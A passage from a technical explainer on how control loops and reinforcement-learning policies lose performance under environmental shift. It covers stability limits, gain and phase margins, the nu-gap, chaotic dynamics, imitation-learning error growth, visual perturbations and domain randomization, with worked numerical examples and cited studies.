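W₀ is the Wasserstein distance between the starting distributions, and W is the largest distance between the outcomes of a single step. The bound is linear in both distances, but the term for the starting state grows in proportion to the run's length, while the term for the dynamics grows with its square.

The constants A and B express the assumptions. A limits how much value can change per unit of distance between states, which is the kind of smoothness that Fan and Ramadge doubt. B limits how fast the two distributions of visited states drift apart. The gap between them is assumed to grow by at most B × W per step, however large it already is, so it can add up over the run, as it does with L = 1, but it can't compound.

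Qian and colleagues call these assumptions reasonably mild, and they are for a loop that corrects its errors. But for a loop with L = 1.1 that reaches the limits in the table above, the gap grows by about 107w in the 50th step and 12,500w in the 100th. B would have to be at least 12,500w to cover 100 steps, so the growth would appear quadratic while B itself increased exponentially with the number of steps.

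Their experiments don't test whether the loss is linear in the shift. They trained DQN agents in two small grid games in which the environment replaced between 0 and 70% of the agent's actions with random ones, then tested the agents without this interference. The gap between training and deployment increased with the interference, but each level had its own trained agents, so the results don't show how a fixed controller degrades as the shift grows. The bound also concerns the quality of individual decisions, not the return.

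### When small changes do not add up

A short task leaves little time for errors to build up. Lobel and Parr also derive their bound for runs of H steps without discounting:

loss ≤ H − (2/e)(1 − (1 − e/2)ᴴ)

With e = 0.02, the largest loss is 4% of the maximum for a 10-step task, 37% for 100 steps and 90% for 1,000 steps. Resets limit the loss in the same way as shorter tasks. A robot arm that returns to the same position after every 100 steps can lose at most 37% over 1,000 steps, because each new task starts without the errors of the last. Some training methods deliberately restart a learned model from a recorded state after it has predicted only a few steps ahead, often fewer than ten according to Luo and colleagues. Fan and Ramadge prove that these restarts reduce the accumulated error.

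Recovery can matter as much as the length of the run. Suppose the robot in the two-state example has a 10% chance each second of getting up after a fall. At γ = 0.99 and e = 0.02, the loss falls from 50% to 8%, about the same as for a robot that can't get up but has an effective horizon of only 10 steps. The robot boat also recovered from its one miss with a weakened thruster.

Traffic queues show how recovery can depend on load. If two identical approaches have the same arrivals and fixed green times, but one starts with five more cars, the difference stays at five for as long as both queues use the whole green, which corresponds to L = 1. It disappears once both queues have emptied. In the simple queue model used earlier, a busy spell lasts on average twice the mean service time at a load of 0.50 and 20 times at 0.95. The effects of a small error therefore last much longer near capacity,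 and later errors add to them before they clear.

Finally, a shift may affect only states that the controller rarely visits. The simulation lemma uses the largest change in any state, but Fan and Ramadge show that the average change over the visited states can replace it. Suppose the dynamics change by an L1 distance of 0.5, but only in states that account for 0.1% of the discounted steps in training. At γ = 0.99, the worst-case limit on the loss is 96%. The average change is only 0.0005, for which the original lemma limits the loss to 2.5%.

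Luo and colleagues describe another version, which compares the distributions of states, actions and next states over whole runs. For a fixed policy, its bound on the loss grows linearly with the horizon instead of quadratically. They conclude that this solves the problem of compounding errors for learned models. When the environment shifts, however, the accumulation mostly moves into the measured difference between the distributions, because that difference includes how far the visited states have drifted apart during the run.

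Whether a state is rare enough to ignore also depends on the length of the run. A controller that acts once a second reaches a one-in-a-thousand state three or four times an hour. Increasing the effective horizon from 100 steps to 1,000 raises the limit from 2.5% to 25%.

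## What happens when a shift brings the control loop close to instability?

The bounds in the previous section assume a fixed L, the factor by which one step can multiply an error, but a shift can change L. If L rises from just below 1 to just above it, errors that used to fade start to grow, so a tiny change in the dynamics can ruin the controller's performance.

### A loop with one variable

Let x be a quantity that a controller tries to keep at zero, such as a boat's distance from its planned course. Every second it changes according to

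x′ = a·x + b·u + w

Here a is the share of the deviation that would remain without control, u is the controller's correction, b is the strength of the actuator, and w is a random disturbance with variance σ². Suppose the controller always applies u = −k·x. Then

x′ = r·x + w, with r = a − b·k

Each step multiplies the variance of x by r² and adds σ². If r lies between −1 and 1, the variance settles at

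σ² / (1 − r²)

The variance of x grows for as long as the run lasts when r is 1 or more, so r = 1 is the stability limit. If the cost of each step is x², the average cost equals the variance.

For a given x, the next state is Gaussian with mean r·x and variance σ², so changing r by Δr gives a KL divergence of (Δr·x)²/(2σ²). Its average over the states visited in training is Δr²/(2(1 − r²)).

| r in training | r in use | One-step KL | Cost relative to training |
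|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.007 | 1.95 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.021 | 9.5 |
| 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.026 | No limit |
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.005 | 1.01 |
| 0 | 0.23 | 0.026 | 1.06 |

A shift with a KL of 0.026 makes the cost unbounded in the loop that starts at r = 0.9 and adds 6% to the cost in the loop that starts at r = 0. KL partly reflects the difference between the loops, since raising r by 0.10 gives a KL five times larger from r = 0.9 than from r = 0, where x varies less. But the cost depends mainly on how much of the distance to the stability limit the shift covers, which KL doesn't measure. Close to the limit, halving the remaining distance roughly doubles the cost.

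KL adds up over the steps of a run, so 0.026 per step becomes 2.6 over 100 steps. An engineer with a few minutes of data could therefore probably tell that something had changed. The same data would also give an estimate of r, the correlation between one deviation and the next, which is more useful here than KL.

The limit is harder to see in short tests. In 100-step runs that start at zero, the average cost is only ten times as high at r = 1 as at r = 0.9, but at r = 1.1 it is about ten million times as high as at r = 0.9. Discounting also makes the limit harder to see. With γ = 0.99, the discounted cost at r = 1 is 20 times the training cost, and it stays finite until r reaches 1.005.

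In practice, the performance loss is usually limited, because a boat that drifts far enough runs aground. Suppose the controller fails whenever x is more than 7σ from zero. It would then fail 0.2% of the time at r = 0.9, 3% at 0.95, 32% at 0.99 and, over a long run, nearly all the time at 1.00. The failure rate stays almost flat as r increases, then rises steeply.

Some shifts leave r unchanged. If a rises from 1 to 1.05 and b from 1 to 1.5, a controller with k = 0.1 still gives r = 0.9, so its performance doesn't drop. Vignola, Zeilinger and Lee (2026) point out in *Polylogarithmic Regret via Certainty Equivalence in Degenerate LQR* that data collected under a fixed linear controller can't be used to distinguish between systems with the same closed loop.

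### A flat start and a sudden end

Mania and colleagues use an exact formula for linear systems that shows both the flat start of the regret curve and how the curve ends. For one variable it is

regret = (R + b²P)(k − k*)² × σ² / (1 − r²)

R is the penalty on control effort in the cost function x² + R·u², k* is the best gain for the shifted system, and P is a positive number that comes from calculating k*. The first factor in the product is the weighted squared error in the gain, and the second is the variance that the old gain produces on the shifted system.

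With a = b = σ = 1 and R = 90, the best gain is exactly 0.1, which gives r = 0.9 and an average cost of 10. So a controller can be optimal in training and still be close to the stability limit, because control effort is penalized heavily. Now suppose a rises while the gain stays at 0.1.

| Rise in a | Weighted gain error | Variance | Regret | Cost with the best gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 5.8 | 0.06 | 11.0 |
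| 0.02 | 0.044 | 6.5 | 0.29 | 12.1 |
| 0.04 | 0.21 | 8.6 | 1.8 | 14.5 |
| 0.08 | 1.1 | 25 | 28 | 20.4 |
| 0.10 | 1.9 | No limit | No limit | 23.7 |

The gain error grows roughly with the square of the shift at first and stays finite throughout. For small shifts the variance hardly changes, so the regret follows the gain error and rises slowly at first. Near the stability limit, growth in the variance causes most of the increase in regret.

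The share of the loss that a better controller could avoid also grows with the shift. At a rise of 0.01, the old controller's cost increases by about 1.05, and the best gain would avoid only 0.06 of that increase. At 0.08, the cost increases by 38, and the best gain would avoid 28. At 0.10, the old controller no longer stabilizes the system, while the best one still does, at 2.4 times the original cost.

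Mania and colleagues proved a bound on regret that grows with the square of the model error. The bound holds only while its value is below the variance of the noise. It is larger when even the optimal controller returns the system to zero slowly, so in loops close to instability it holds only for smaller errors.

This threshold can be far below the stability limit. For the numbers above, the theorem covers an error in a of at most about 0.001, but the loop remains stable up to 0.1. No single threshold works for every system. Mania and colleagues describe a system with a = 1 and a very weak actuator. It is controllable, but if a designer's model sets the actuator's strength to exactly zero, the designer cannot find a stabilizing controller, however small the model's error.

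The earlier method of Dean and colleagues allows for model error in the design. Its linear guarantee is weaker but holds for much larger errors. Mania and colleagues conclude that designing for robustness matters when uncertainty is moderate, and note that Dean and colleagues' experiments showed the same trade-off.

Averages over many shifts or many trained controllers can depend almost entirely on the few cases beyond the stability limit. Vignola and colleagues encounter this problem in a controller that keeps re-estimating its model. They note that an estimate that destabilizes the system can cause very large losses, so even rare ones matter for the expected regret. If the state or the calculated gain becomes too large, their algorithm therefore switches permanently to a controller known to be stable.

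### Gain and phase margins

Control engineers use two margins to measure how far a loop is from instability. The *gain margin* is the range of factors by which the actuator's effect can change before the loop becomes unstable. The *phase margin* is the additional lag, in degrees of a cycle, that the loop can tolerate.

The distance to instability depends on what shifts. The table below compares a gentle controller (k = 0.1) with a forceful one (k = 1) for the system with a = b = 1.

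| Shift | Gentle controller | Forceful controller |
|---|---|---|
| a rises from 1 | Unstable at 1.1 | Unstable at 2 |
| Actuator becomes stronger | Unstable at 20 times the strength | Unstable at twice the strength |
| Measurements arrive one step late | Average squared deviation rises by 11% | Swings grow without limit |

The forceful controller is ten times further from the stability limit when the shift makes the system itself less stable, but a single step of delay is enough to make the loop unstable. How close a loop is to instability therefore depends on the kind of shift. The robot boat trained without a limit on thrust changes behaved somewhat like the forceful controller, and its sensitivity to a delayed position signal is consistent with a small phase margin.

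Wafi (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Smith-Predictor Delay Compensation*, derives a limit for delays that differ from the expected ones. A Smith predictor uses a model to estimate what the output would be without the delay, so that a controller trained without delay can work with one. For a linear controller on a system that is stable by itself, the loop is guaranteed to stay stable if

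|actual delay − expected delay| × M < 1

M is a peak value that increases as the loop gets faster. For a system that returns to rest with a time constant of one second under proportional control, M equals the gain. The guarantee covers a delay error of 0.5 seconds at a gain of 2 and 0.1 seconds at a gain of 10.

### Optimal controllers with almost no margin

In 1978 John Doyle published an example showing that an optimal controller can have arbitrarily small stability margins. The controller minimizes a quadratic cost for a linear system with Gaussian noise, but it receives only a noisy measurement and uses a model to estimate the rest of the state. The optimal controller has provably good margins when the whole state is measured, but that guarantee is lost when the state has to be estimated.

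Venkataraman and Seiler (2018), in *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used a version of Doyle's system with two state variables, one of them measured, and time steps of 0.1 seconds. Without control, deviations grow by more than 10% per step. They calculated the optimal controller, then used reinforcement learning to search for a policy without a model of the system. The learning method, random search, drew 100,000 sets of four policy parameters and kept the set with the highest reward.

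| Controller | Training cost | Actuator strength at which the loop stays stable | Phase margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 137,300 | 0.980 to 1.0007 | 0.07° |
| Random search | 148,900 | 0.963 to 1.006 | 0.40° |

An actuator 0.1% stronger than in training destabilizes the optimal loop, and one 1% stronger destabilizes the learned loop. Their training scores did not show this. The learned policy has slightly larger stability margins only because the search stopped 8% short of the optimum.

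The margins are small because the cost measures only performance under the training conditions. In Doyle's example, a higher penalty on deviations makes the margins even smaller. Training with stronger random disturbances does too, although it might be expected to help. Venkataraman and Seiler explain that disturbances enter the loop from outside, while an error in the model is inside the loop and changes how it responds to its own output.

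To remedy this, they put the error inside the loop during training by multiplying the controller's output by a random factor between 1 − β and 1 + β, with β between 0 and 0.5. They train for the best average reward and repeated the search 100 times at each level of β. As β increased, the margins widened and the cost under the original conditions rose, so β sets the trade-off between robustness and performance.

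A repeat of the experiment used a simplified model of a flexible aircraft, which is stable without control. Without random factors in training, the 100 learned policies had costs 6 to 21% above the optimum. Their disk margins, which allow for simultaneous changes in gain and phase, varied far more, from 1.012 to 1.396. A margin of 1.012 guarantees stability only if actuator strength changes by no more than about 1% either way, while 1.396 allows an increase of almost 40%. Policies with similar training scores can therefore differ greatly in how close they are to instability.

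These experiments show that reinforcement learning can produce loops with tiny margins, but not that it usually does. Both systems were known for this weakness, the policies had only four or six parameters, and Venkataraman and Seiler calculated the rewards exactly instead of estimating them from simulated runs. Mania and colleagues also point out that Doyle's example doesn't contradict their guarantee. Doyle showed that no margin holds for every such system, while the threshold in their guarantee depends on the system.

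Margins are harder to calculate for neural networks, because standard methods first replace the loop with a linear approximation. Kim (2022), in *Improved Robustness Analysis of Reinforcement Learning Embedded Control Systems*, tested this approach on a pendulum with a policy trained by DDPG, a method for continuous actions. The policy brings the pendulum to rest at a slight tilt from upright, where the policy's torque balances gravity. If the pendulum becomes heavier, this resting point moves, and the network may respond differently at the new one. The usual approximation ignores this movement, and it classed the loop as stable over a whole range of masses and lengths, although the loop was unstable in a significant part of that range.

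Kim's improved method allows for the movement, but it still estimated the smallest destabilizing change at about 1.9, in kilograms or metres, when the true value was about 0.2. Kim attributes the gap mainly to abrupt changes in the network's output. This result suggests that a linear margin can greatly overstate how much change a learned policy can tolerate. The value of 0.2 is not evidence that the policy was fragile, because Kim deliberately chose a starting point close to the unstable region.

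### Distances that take feedback into account

KL and the other common measures compare two systems without regard to the controller. Control theorists have developed distances that compare them by their behaviour under feedback. The best known is the ν-gap (nu-gap), also called the Vinnicombe metric after Glenn Vinnicombe. Guerrero, Sandberg and Rojas (2026), in *Data-Driven Estimation of Vinnicombe metric*, define it for linear systems with one input and one output. Let G₀ and G be the responses of the two systems to a sine wave, as complex numbers that combine amplitude and lag. The ν-gap is the largest value over all frequencies of

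|G₀ − G| / √((1 + |G₀|²)(1 + |G|²))

The gap between two systems ranges from 0 to 1. Some pairs have a gap of 1 because of a further condition on how many times a curve winds around a point.

The denominator accounts for feedback. Responses of 1 and 2 are 0.32 apart, but responses of 1,000 and 2,000 are only 0.0005 apart. If a system responds that strongly, even weak feedback keeps its output close to the target, so doubling the response makes little difference.

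Each pair of system and controller also has a stability margin between 0 and 1. If the ν-gap between the old and new systems is smaller than the controller's margin on the old system, the controller stabilizes the new system too. In the one-variable example, raising a from 1 to 1.1 produces a ν-gap of 0.0995. The gentle controller's margin is also 0.0995, and its loop does become unstable at a = 1.1. The forceful controller has a margin of 0.32 and remains stable. At a = 1.05, the gentle controller has about half its margin left, and its average squared deviation has nearly doubled.

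A controller can still work when the gap is larger than its margin. Doubling the actuator's strength produces a ν-gap of 0.33, more than three times the gentle controller's margin, yet it reduces that loop's variance by 47%. Guerrero and colleagues' restatement of Vinnicombe's result explains why. A gap of at most β guarantees stability for every controller with a margin above β. If the gap is larger than β, at least one such controller fails, but not necessarily the one in use. The ν-gap is therefore a worst-case measure, like the bounds in the previous section, but it takes the worst case over controllers.

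Calculating the ν-gap normally requires a model of both systems, but Guerrero and colleagues estimate it from experiments. They apply the same input to the real system and the model, compare the outputs, and design the next input to concentrate on the frequencies where the two differ most. In simulations of gas turbines, their estimates closely matched the values that standard software computed from models of both systems. An engineer could use such a method on site if the system is nearly linear and it is safe to apply test signals.

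Some evidence suggests that a distance of this type predicts how well learned behaviour transfers. In *Experience Selection Using Dynamics Similarity for Efficient Multi-Source Transfer Learning Between Robots*, Sorocky, Zhou and Schoellig (2020) used a variant to choose which quadrotor's experience should help another follow hand-drawn paths. Experience from the most similar quadrotor improved performance by 62% compared with a poor choice. However, they transferred a statistical model of the dynamics, not a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

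The margin is difficult to obtain for a neural policy because the formula for the margin requires a linear controller. A guarantee would therefore need a justified linear approximation of the network, and Kim's pendulum shows how misleading such an approximation can be. Wafi calculates ν-gaps between the systems on which he tests a DDPG controller, but uses them only to measure how far apart the systems are. He also gives a test that works directly for a non-linear policy with a limited slope and holds for any constant delay, but it is very restrictive. With one variable, the policy's strongest response to a deviation must be weaker than the system's own tendency to return to rest, so the test can't cover any system that needs a controller to keep it stable.

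### Chaotic loops

Beyond the stability limit, errors can grow until the system fails, but some systems keep moving within a bounded range while nearby trajectories separate. Chaotic systems, such as a double pendulum, behave this way. The largest *Lyapunov exponent*, λ, measures how quickly the trajectories separate. A small difference between them grows roughly in proportion to e^(λt), so if λ = 0.1 per step, the difference grows by about 10.5% each step. In a stable loop, λ is negative.

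Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023), in *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization*, study how the return changes when errors grow faster than discounting shrinks them, that is, when λ > −ln γ. At γ = 0.99, this happens once λ exceeds 0.01. Below this value, a small change in the starting state changes the return at most in proportion. Above it, they prove only that

change in return ≤ C × (change in starting state)^α, with α = −ln γ / λ

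A function with this property is Hölder continuous with exponent α. It has no jumps, but it can be infinitely steep if α is less than 1.

The bound follows from asking when two runs lose touch with each other. Let δ be their initial difference, on a scale where the largest possible difference is 1. The difference reaches 1 after about ln(1/δ)/λ steps, and from then on the two runs may have nothing in common. What remains at stake is the share of the discounted return that comes after that point, which works out as δ^α. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.1, α is about 0.1:

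| Initial difference | Steps until the runs are unrelated | Share of the return still to come |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 69 | 50% |
| 0.000001 | 138 | 25% |
| 0.000000001 | 207 | 12% |

Halving the bound requires an initial difference about 1,000 times smaller. This is much steeper than the square-root law for KL, and it has a different cause. The differences in this table are physical distances, and the steepness comes from the dynamics.

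The result is an upper bound on the change in return, and the actual change can be much smaller. If every state has the same cost, the return doesn't change at all, however chaotic the motion. The return also changes little if all the trajectories are about equally good. For example, a running robot may cover the same distance even if its steps fall in different places. Wang, Herbert and Gao expect the bound to be tight when the cost clearly distinguishes between trajectories that have separated.

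The proof of the bound covers changes in the starting state and in the policy's parameters, not changes in the environment. It can also cover a physical parameter such as friction if we treat that parameter as an extra part of the state that stays constant during a run. A shift in friction is then a change in the starting state. For the theorem to apply, the next state must depend smoothly enough on friction, differences must grow no faster than e^(λt) in this larger system, and the policy must respond continuously to the state. The last condition excludes controllers that switch between separate actions, like the traffic signal in Orem.

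One of the paper's examples applies almost directly to an environmental shift. A controller multiplies the deviation by a fixed factor above 1 at every step, up to a maximum deviation of 1, and each step costs 1 plus the deviation. If the deviation starts at zero and nothing disturbs it, it stays at zero, and the total discounted cost is 100 with a discount factor of γ = 0.99. If the controller's factor is 1.105 and a random push of between 0.001 and 0.002 is added at each step, the deviation reaches its maximum within about 70 steps and the total cost rises to at least 149. The Wasserstein distance between the distributions of a step's outcome with and without the push is only 0.0015.

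In the paper, the disturbance comes from randomness in the policy, but the same disturbance from the environment would produce the same states and cost. Wang, Herbert and Gao conclude that distances such as Wasserstein are too coarse to capture this kind of sensitivity. The loop in this example was unstable from the beginning, though not chaotic, and training without any disturbance would never have exposed the instability.

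It is unclear how often trained controllers operate in this regime. Wang, Herbert and Gao estimated α for policy networks with random, untrained weights by randomly changing the parameters by different amounts and measuring how much the returns varied. For an inverted pendulum, the return varied smoothly with the parameters. For the acrobot, a two-link pendulum known for chaotic motion, they estimated α = 0.43 at γ = 0.9. An engineer could use the same method but vary friction or mass instead of the policy's parameters. In *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient* (2025), Wang, Zhang and Gao write that the largest Lyapunov exponent is typically positive in many continuous-control environments. That can't hold for every trained policy, because a controller that keeps a pendulum balanced must make small deviations shrink.

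Fixed-length runs also soften the effect. Wang, Herbert and Gao note that the return is smooth if the run is finite and the dynamics are differentiable. It can still be very steep, since λ = 0.1 multiplies a small difference by about 22,000 over 100 steps. Returns measured at a few levels of shift would scatter erratically, and a slightly larger shift may well give a better result than a smaller one.

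## What does the learned policy itself add to the loss?

Many of the unstable loops in the previous section used simple fixed gains, so a controller can fail abruptly even if it isn't learned. Comparing the policy with an ideal fixed controller isolates the part of the loss that comes from learning. The ideal controller takes the best action for the training conditions in every state, including states that never occurred in training.

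The opening section gave an example in which travel time rises from 75 to 110 seconds when the traffic changes, and the best controller for the new traffic takes 100 seconds. Suppose the ideal fixed controller takes 74 seconds before the change and 104 after it. The performance drop of 35 seconds then has three parts:

| Source of the loss | Calculation | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| The new traffic is harder, even for the best controller | 100 − 74 | 26 |
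| The ideal controller stays fixed | 104 − 100 | 4 |
| The learned policy falls further behind the ideal one | (110 − 104) − (75 − 74) | 5 |

Nobody has the ideal controller for a real task, so researchers compare the learned policy with a conventional controller as a rough substitute. The learned policy can lose less than the conventional one. *Learning to Fly* (2026) tests drone controllers that track a target with a camera. With noise in the visual input, two policies trained with PPO lost 25% and 27% of their reward, while two classical controllers lost 37% and 39%. However, the learned policies tracked the target less accurately in undisturbed conditions.

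### Behaviour outside the training data

Training adjusts a network's parameters until its actions score well in the states that occur during training. Many different parameter settings score about equally well in those states but produce different actions elsewhere. The action in an unfamiliar state therefore depends largely on the network's architecture and on chance.

A small shift can make rare states common. In the simple queue model used earlier, the probability of at least 40 vehicles in a queue is ρ⁴⁰, where ρ is the load. At a load of 0.83 this is 0.06%, or about two seconds in an hour. In the earlier example, moving 0.02 of the traffic raised one movement's load to 0.96, and at that load queues this long are eventually present about a fifth of the time. A policy that observes the whole queue would often receive inputs that were rare in its training. A policy with detectors that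 reach only 30 metres, as in Orem, would receive familiar inputs, but the best response to them might have changed.

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2023) show in *Analyzing Generalization in Policy Networks* how a network's form can determine its behaviour far from its training data. Their policies move an object along a line to a target, with an acceleration of up to 5 in either direction. The networks use tanh, a function that levels off at −1 and 1 for large inputs. When the position and velocity are both large, nearly every unit in the first layer has levelled off, and doubling both numbers hardly changes the output. The boundary between accelerating and braking is then a straight line, so the policy starts to brake at a distance proportional to the object's speed, but the distance needed to stop grows with the square of the speed.

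Suppose the policy starts to brake when the remaining distance in metres equals the speed in metres per second. From a standing start 20 metres away, the object reaches 10 metres per second halfway and stops on target. From 60 metres away, it reaches 20 metres per second with 20 metres left. It needs 40 metres to stop, so it overshoots by 20. The physics is the same from both starting points, and a controller that used the correct braking distance would not overshoot from either, so the loss comes entirely from the learned policy.

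Zhang, Han and colleagues found nearly straight boundaries far from the target in policies trained with four methods, including PPO. They used networks without the usual constant terms, and networks with other activation functions would extrapolate differently.

Even a brief disturbance can push a system into unfamiliar states. *Beyond Patch Removal* (2026) studies how well robot policies recover after a misleading visual pattern disappears, compared with matched runs. The camera input is back to normal by then, so any remaining loss must come from the state the disturbance left the robot in.

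### When two estimates cross

The traffic controller in Orem takes the action with the highest estimated return, so its decision can reverse when two estimates cross. Suppose a signal can give green to either the main street or a side street, and x is the average number of vehicles detected on the side street over the last few seconds. The network's estimates are:

main street green: 60 − x  
side street green: 50 + x

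The two estimates are equal at x = 5. At x = 4.9, the main street's estimate is 55.1 and the side street's is 54.9, so the main street gets the green light. At x = 5.1, the values swap and the side street gets it.

This reversal has little effect on performance if the estimates are accurate, because the two actions are then almost equally good. Giving green to the main street at x = 5.1 would lose only 0.2. Suppose instead that roadworks block the exit from the side street, and the true value of giving it green at x = 5.1 is 45. The network's estimate is still 55.1, so the policy switches to the side street and loses 9.9 compared with the main street's 54.9.

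Small losses matter if they recur. A loss of 0.2 at every step adds up to 20 with a discount factor of 0.99. Sensor noise can also push x back and forth across 5, so that the lights keep changing and vehicles lose time at each change. Estimates for different actions are often close, because a single second of green seldom affects the total return much. In this example, an error of 0.4% in one estimate can reverse the decision at x = 4.9.

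### Exponential growth of imitation errors

Policies with continuous actions don't have to switch abruptly, but their errors can still grow very quickly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves this for systems that seem easy to control. Their dynamics are smooth, and the effect of any disturbance fades exponentially, with or without the expert's control. The expert is smooth and deterministic. The learner has recordings of the expert but doesn't know the dynamics and can't experiment. Its policy must be smooth and respond only to the current state, and any randomness in its actions must be the same in every state.

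For any learning method that produces such policies, there are problems of this kind in which the error over a run of H steps is at least proportional to

1.05ᴴ × the error achievable on the expert's data

until it reaches a cap that depends on how smooth the policy is. The factor 1.05ᴴ is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200.

The proof uses two systems that look identical in the expert's data. Each has two variables, x and y, and in the relevant recordings y varies while x stays at zero. In system A, x would grow by 20% per step on its own, but its interaction with y holds it back. In system B, x changes sign and shrinks by 5% at each step. Both systems are stable without control.

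In both systems, the expert's actions cancel the effect of y on x, and the recordings show this. In system A, the cancellation removes what was holding x back, so the expert also has to correct x directly. The recordings never show that correction because x is always zero in them. The learner therefore has to guess how to respond to x. The table shows the factor by which x is multiplied at each step, for one choice of the constants in the proof:

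| Learner's response to x | Factor in system A | Factor in system B |
|---|---|---|
| −1.2, the expert's response in A | 0 | −2.15 |
| 0.95, the expert's response in B | 2.15 | 0 |
| 0, no response | 1.2 | −0.95 |
| −0.125, the best compromise | 1.075 | −1.075 |

The two factors always differ by 2.15, so at least one of them has a magnitude of 1.075 or more. A small imitation error elsewhere moves x slightly away from zero, and a factor of 1.075 per step multiplies that deviation by about 1,400 over 100 steps. Doing nothing would be stable, but it would not match what the expert does about y.

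Simchowitz and colleagues also trained policies on a system of this kind. With plain behaviour cloning, which trains a network to predict the expert's actions, the error on held-out expert data fell during training while the error when the policy controlled the system rose. Random actions did better than any learned policy, because the system is stable when left alone. If the system is unstable without control and has enough dimensions, the lower bound grows as 2ᴴ and applies to every learning method.

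### Action chunks and noisy demonstrations

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) propose two ways around this result in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*. One is action chunking, in which the policy chooses several actions and carries them out without looking at the state in between. If a deviation shrinks by 10% per step on its own, about a third of it remains when the policy next responds, ten steps later. They prove that with long enough chunks, the error in use stays within a constant factor of the error on the demonstrations, however long the run. Predicting several actions but executing only the first does not give this protection.

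Chunking works only if the system is stable without feedback. It helped a simulated robot arm, whose low-level controller already holds the arm near its commanded position, but was disastrous for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot.

For unstable systems, they instead add random noise to the expert's actions during some of the demonstrations and record the actions the expert intended. The recordings show how the expert recovers from small deviations, particularly in the directions where the system amplifies them most. The resulting bound grows only in proportion to the length of the run. On HalfCheetah, adding noise performed about as well as established methods that repeatedly ask the expert for more data.

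Later work shows how much these guarantees depend on their assumptions. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) shows that errors can compound exponentially even when the expert's and learner's actions both change at a limited rate with the state. Its own guarantee requires a stable expert and a stronger kind of smoothness. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) proves that choosing actions from delayed states reduces compounding, but assumes that neither the system nor the learned policy magnifies differences between states. It notes that a learner with both such smooth policies and a small error may not always exist.

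### From imitation errors to environmental shifts

In all of these theorems, the environment is the same in the demonstrations and the test, so all the error comes from imperfect imitation. The lower bounds also cover offline reinforcement learning, which uses only recorded data. They don't cover the usual kind, in which the learner tries out its own actions and so trains on at least some of the consequences of its mistakes.

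The mechanism still matters for shifts, because a shift can cause the first small deviation into states where the policy's response is untested. For example, suppose the shift is from system A to system B, and the policy learned the response −1.2 in system A. As long as x is zero, both systems behave identically, so any distance between them averaged over those training states is zero. But once something disturbs x in system B, the deviation more than doubles at every step.

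But as with the accumulated errors discussed earlier, the growth is exponential in the length of the run, not in the size of the initial error, so the theorems don't imply a loss curve that bends upwards.

### Minor changes in the image

Researchers have known since 2017 that changes too small for people to notice can mislead policies that learn from images. They call such changes adversarial when an algorithm chooses them to do harm. In *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Korkmaz (2024) looked for the changes to which Atari policies are most sensitive, meaning those that most quickly shrink the preferred action's lead over the others. Korkmaz then scored, from 0 to 1, how closely the most sensitive direction of change in one set of images matched that in another. In BankHeist, the score was 0.84 between two ordinary runs, but only 0.10 when the images in one run were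 blurred. A slight blur can therefore expose different weaknesses from those found in clear images.

Adversarial training, which exposes a policy to harmful changes while it learns, did not remove these weaknesses. Policies trained this way were sensitive to different parts of the screen, and in two of three games their sensitivity varied more from moment to moment. Korkmaz also cites earlier experiments from 2023 in which natural changes such as blur and rotation did more damage than adversarial ones, and adversarially trained policies were more vulnerable to the natural changes.

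More recent tests on robots confirm that ordinary visual changes can reduce performance. *Contrastive Action-Image Pre-training for Visuomotor Control* (2026) compares policies with different image encoders, the parts of a network that turn a picture into numbers. All the policies learned from demonstrations under standard conditions, and all did worse when the researchers changed the lighting or placed a red book and a toy tower in the scene. The best encoder had the highest success rate under these changes, but a weaker one, whose original success rate was much lower, sometimes kept a larger share of it.

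*The Temporal Trap* (2025) found a sharper contrast between policies on a task where a robot arm had to push a cube into an outline on a table. When the lighting changed or other objects appeared, a policy that used a single summary of the whole image failed, often with actions that seemed random. A policy that selected information from separate patches of the image completed the task. The task and the visual changes were the same, so the difference came from how the policies processed the image. Both studies used imitation learning and tested a few kinds of change without grading them by size.

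### What robust training does to the curve

Domain randomization varies properties such as mass, friction or sensor delay during training, so that the policy has to work under a range of conditions. The likely effect is a higher gain, as the one-variable loop from the previous section shows. There, a is the share of a deviation that would remain after one step without control. The best gain is 0.1 for a = 1, but minimizing the average cost over a = 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 raises it to about 0.18.

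| Value of a in use | Cost, designed for a = 1 only | Cost, designed for the range |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 10.0 | 12.0 |
| 1.04 | 16.3 | 15.0 |
| 1.08 | 48.0 | 20.6 |
| 1.10 | No limit | 25.5 |
| 1.15 | No limit | 66.3 |
| 1.18 | No limit | No limit |

The controller designed for the range has a 20% higher control cost in the original conditions, but its cost rises more slowly as conditions shift, and its stability limit moves from 1.10 to 1.18. Beyond that limit, the loss is as abrupt as before. The larger gain also means that a stronger actuator destabilizes the loop at 11 times the original strength instead of 20.

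Measurements on trained policies show some of the same effects. *Learning When to Act* (2026) tests policies that decide how long to wait between control updates, with a backup controller that takes over when safety is at risk. For a pendulum with 0.7 times its normal mass, the backup's activation rate averaged 30% after ordinary training, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. After training with masses between 0.6 and 1.4 times normal, the rate was zero, and performance at normal mass was only slightly worse. Randomizing the mass in training made almost no difference for a quadrotor, whose policy already tolerated changes in mass. Because 0.7 lies inside the randomized range, the pendulum result shows that the policy tolerates a wider range of masses, but not how it performs beyond that range.

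*How to Model Your Crazyflie Brushless* (2026) shows more clearly how randomization can reduce precision. It trained controllers for a small quadcopter with different amounts of randomization. Too little made the quadcopter less accurate, mainly in height, probably because its real mass and thrust differed slightly from the model. Too much made the controller considerably worse overall. The study recommends varying mass, inertia and motor properties by 10 to 20% either way. It did not adjust the reward for each level of randomization, though doing so might have reduced the loss.

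According to *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation* (2026), randomization mainly protects against the variations that engineers include in training, and too wide a range can make a policy overcautious. Randomization can also protect against variations left out of training, as it did for the robot boat with the weakened thruster.

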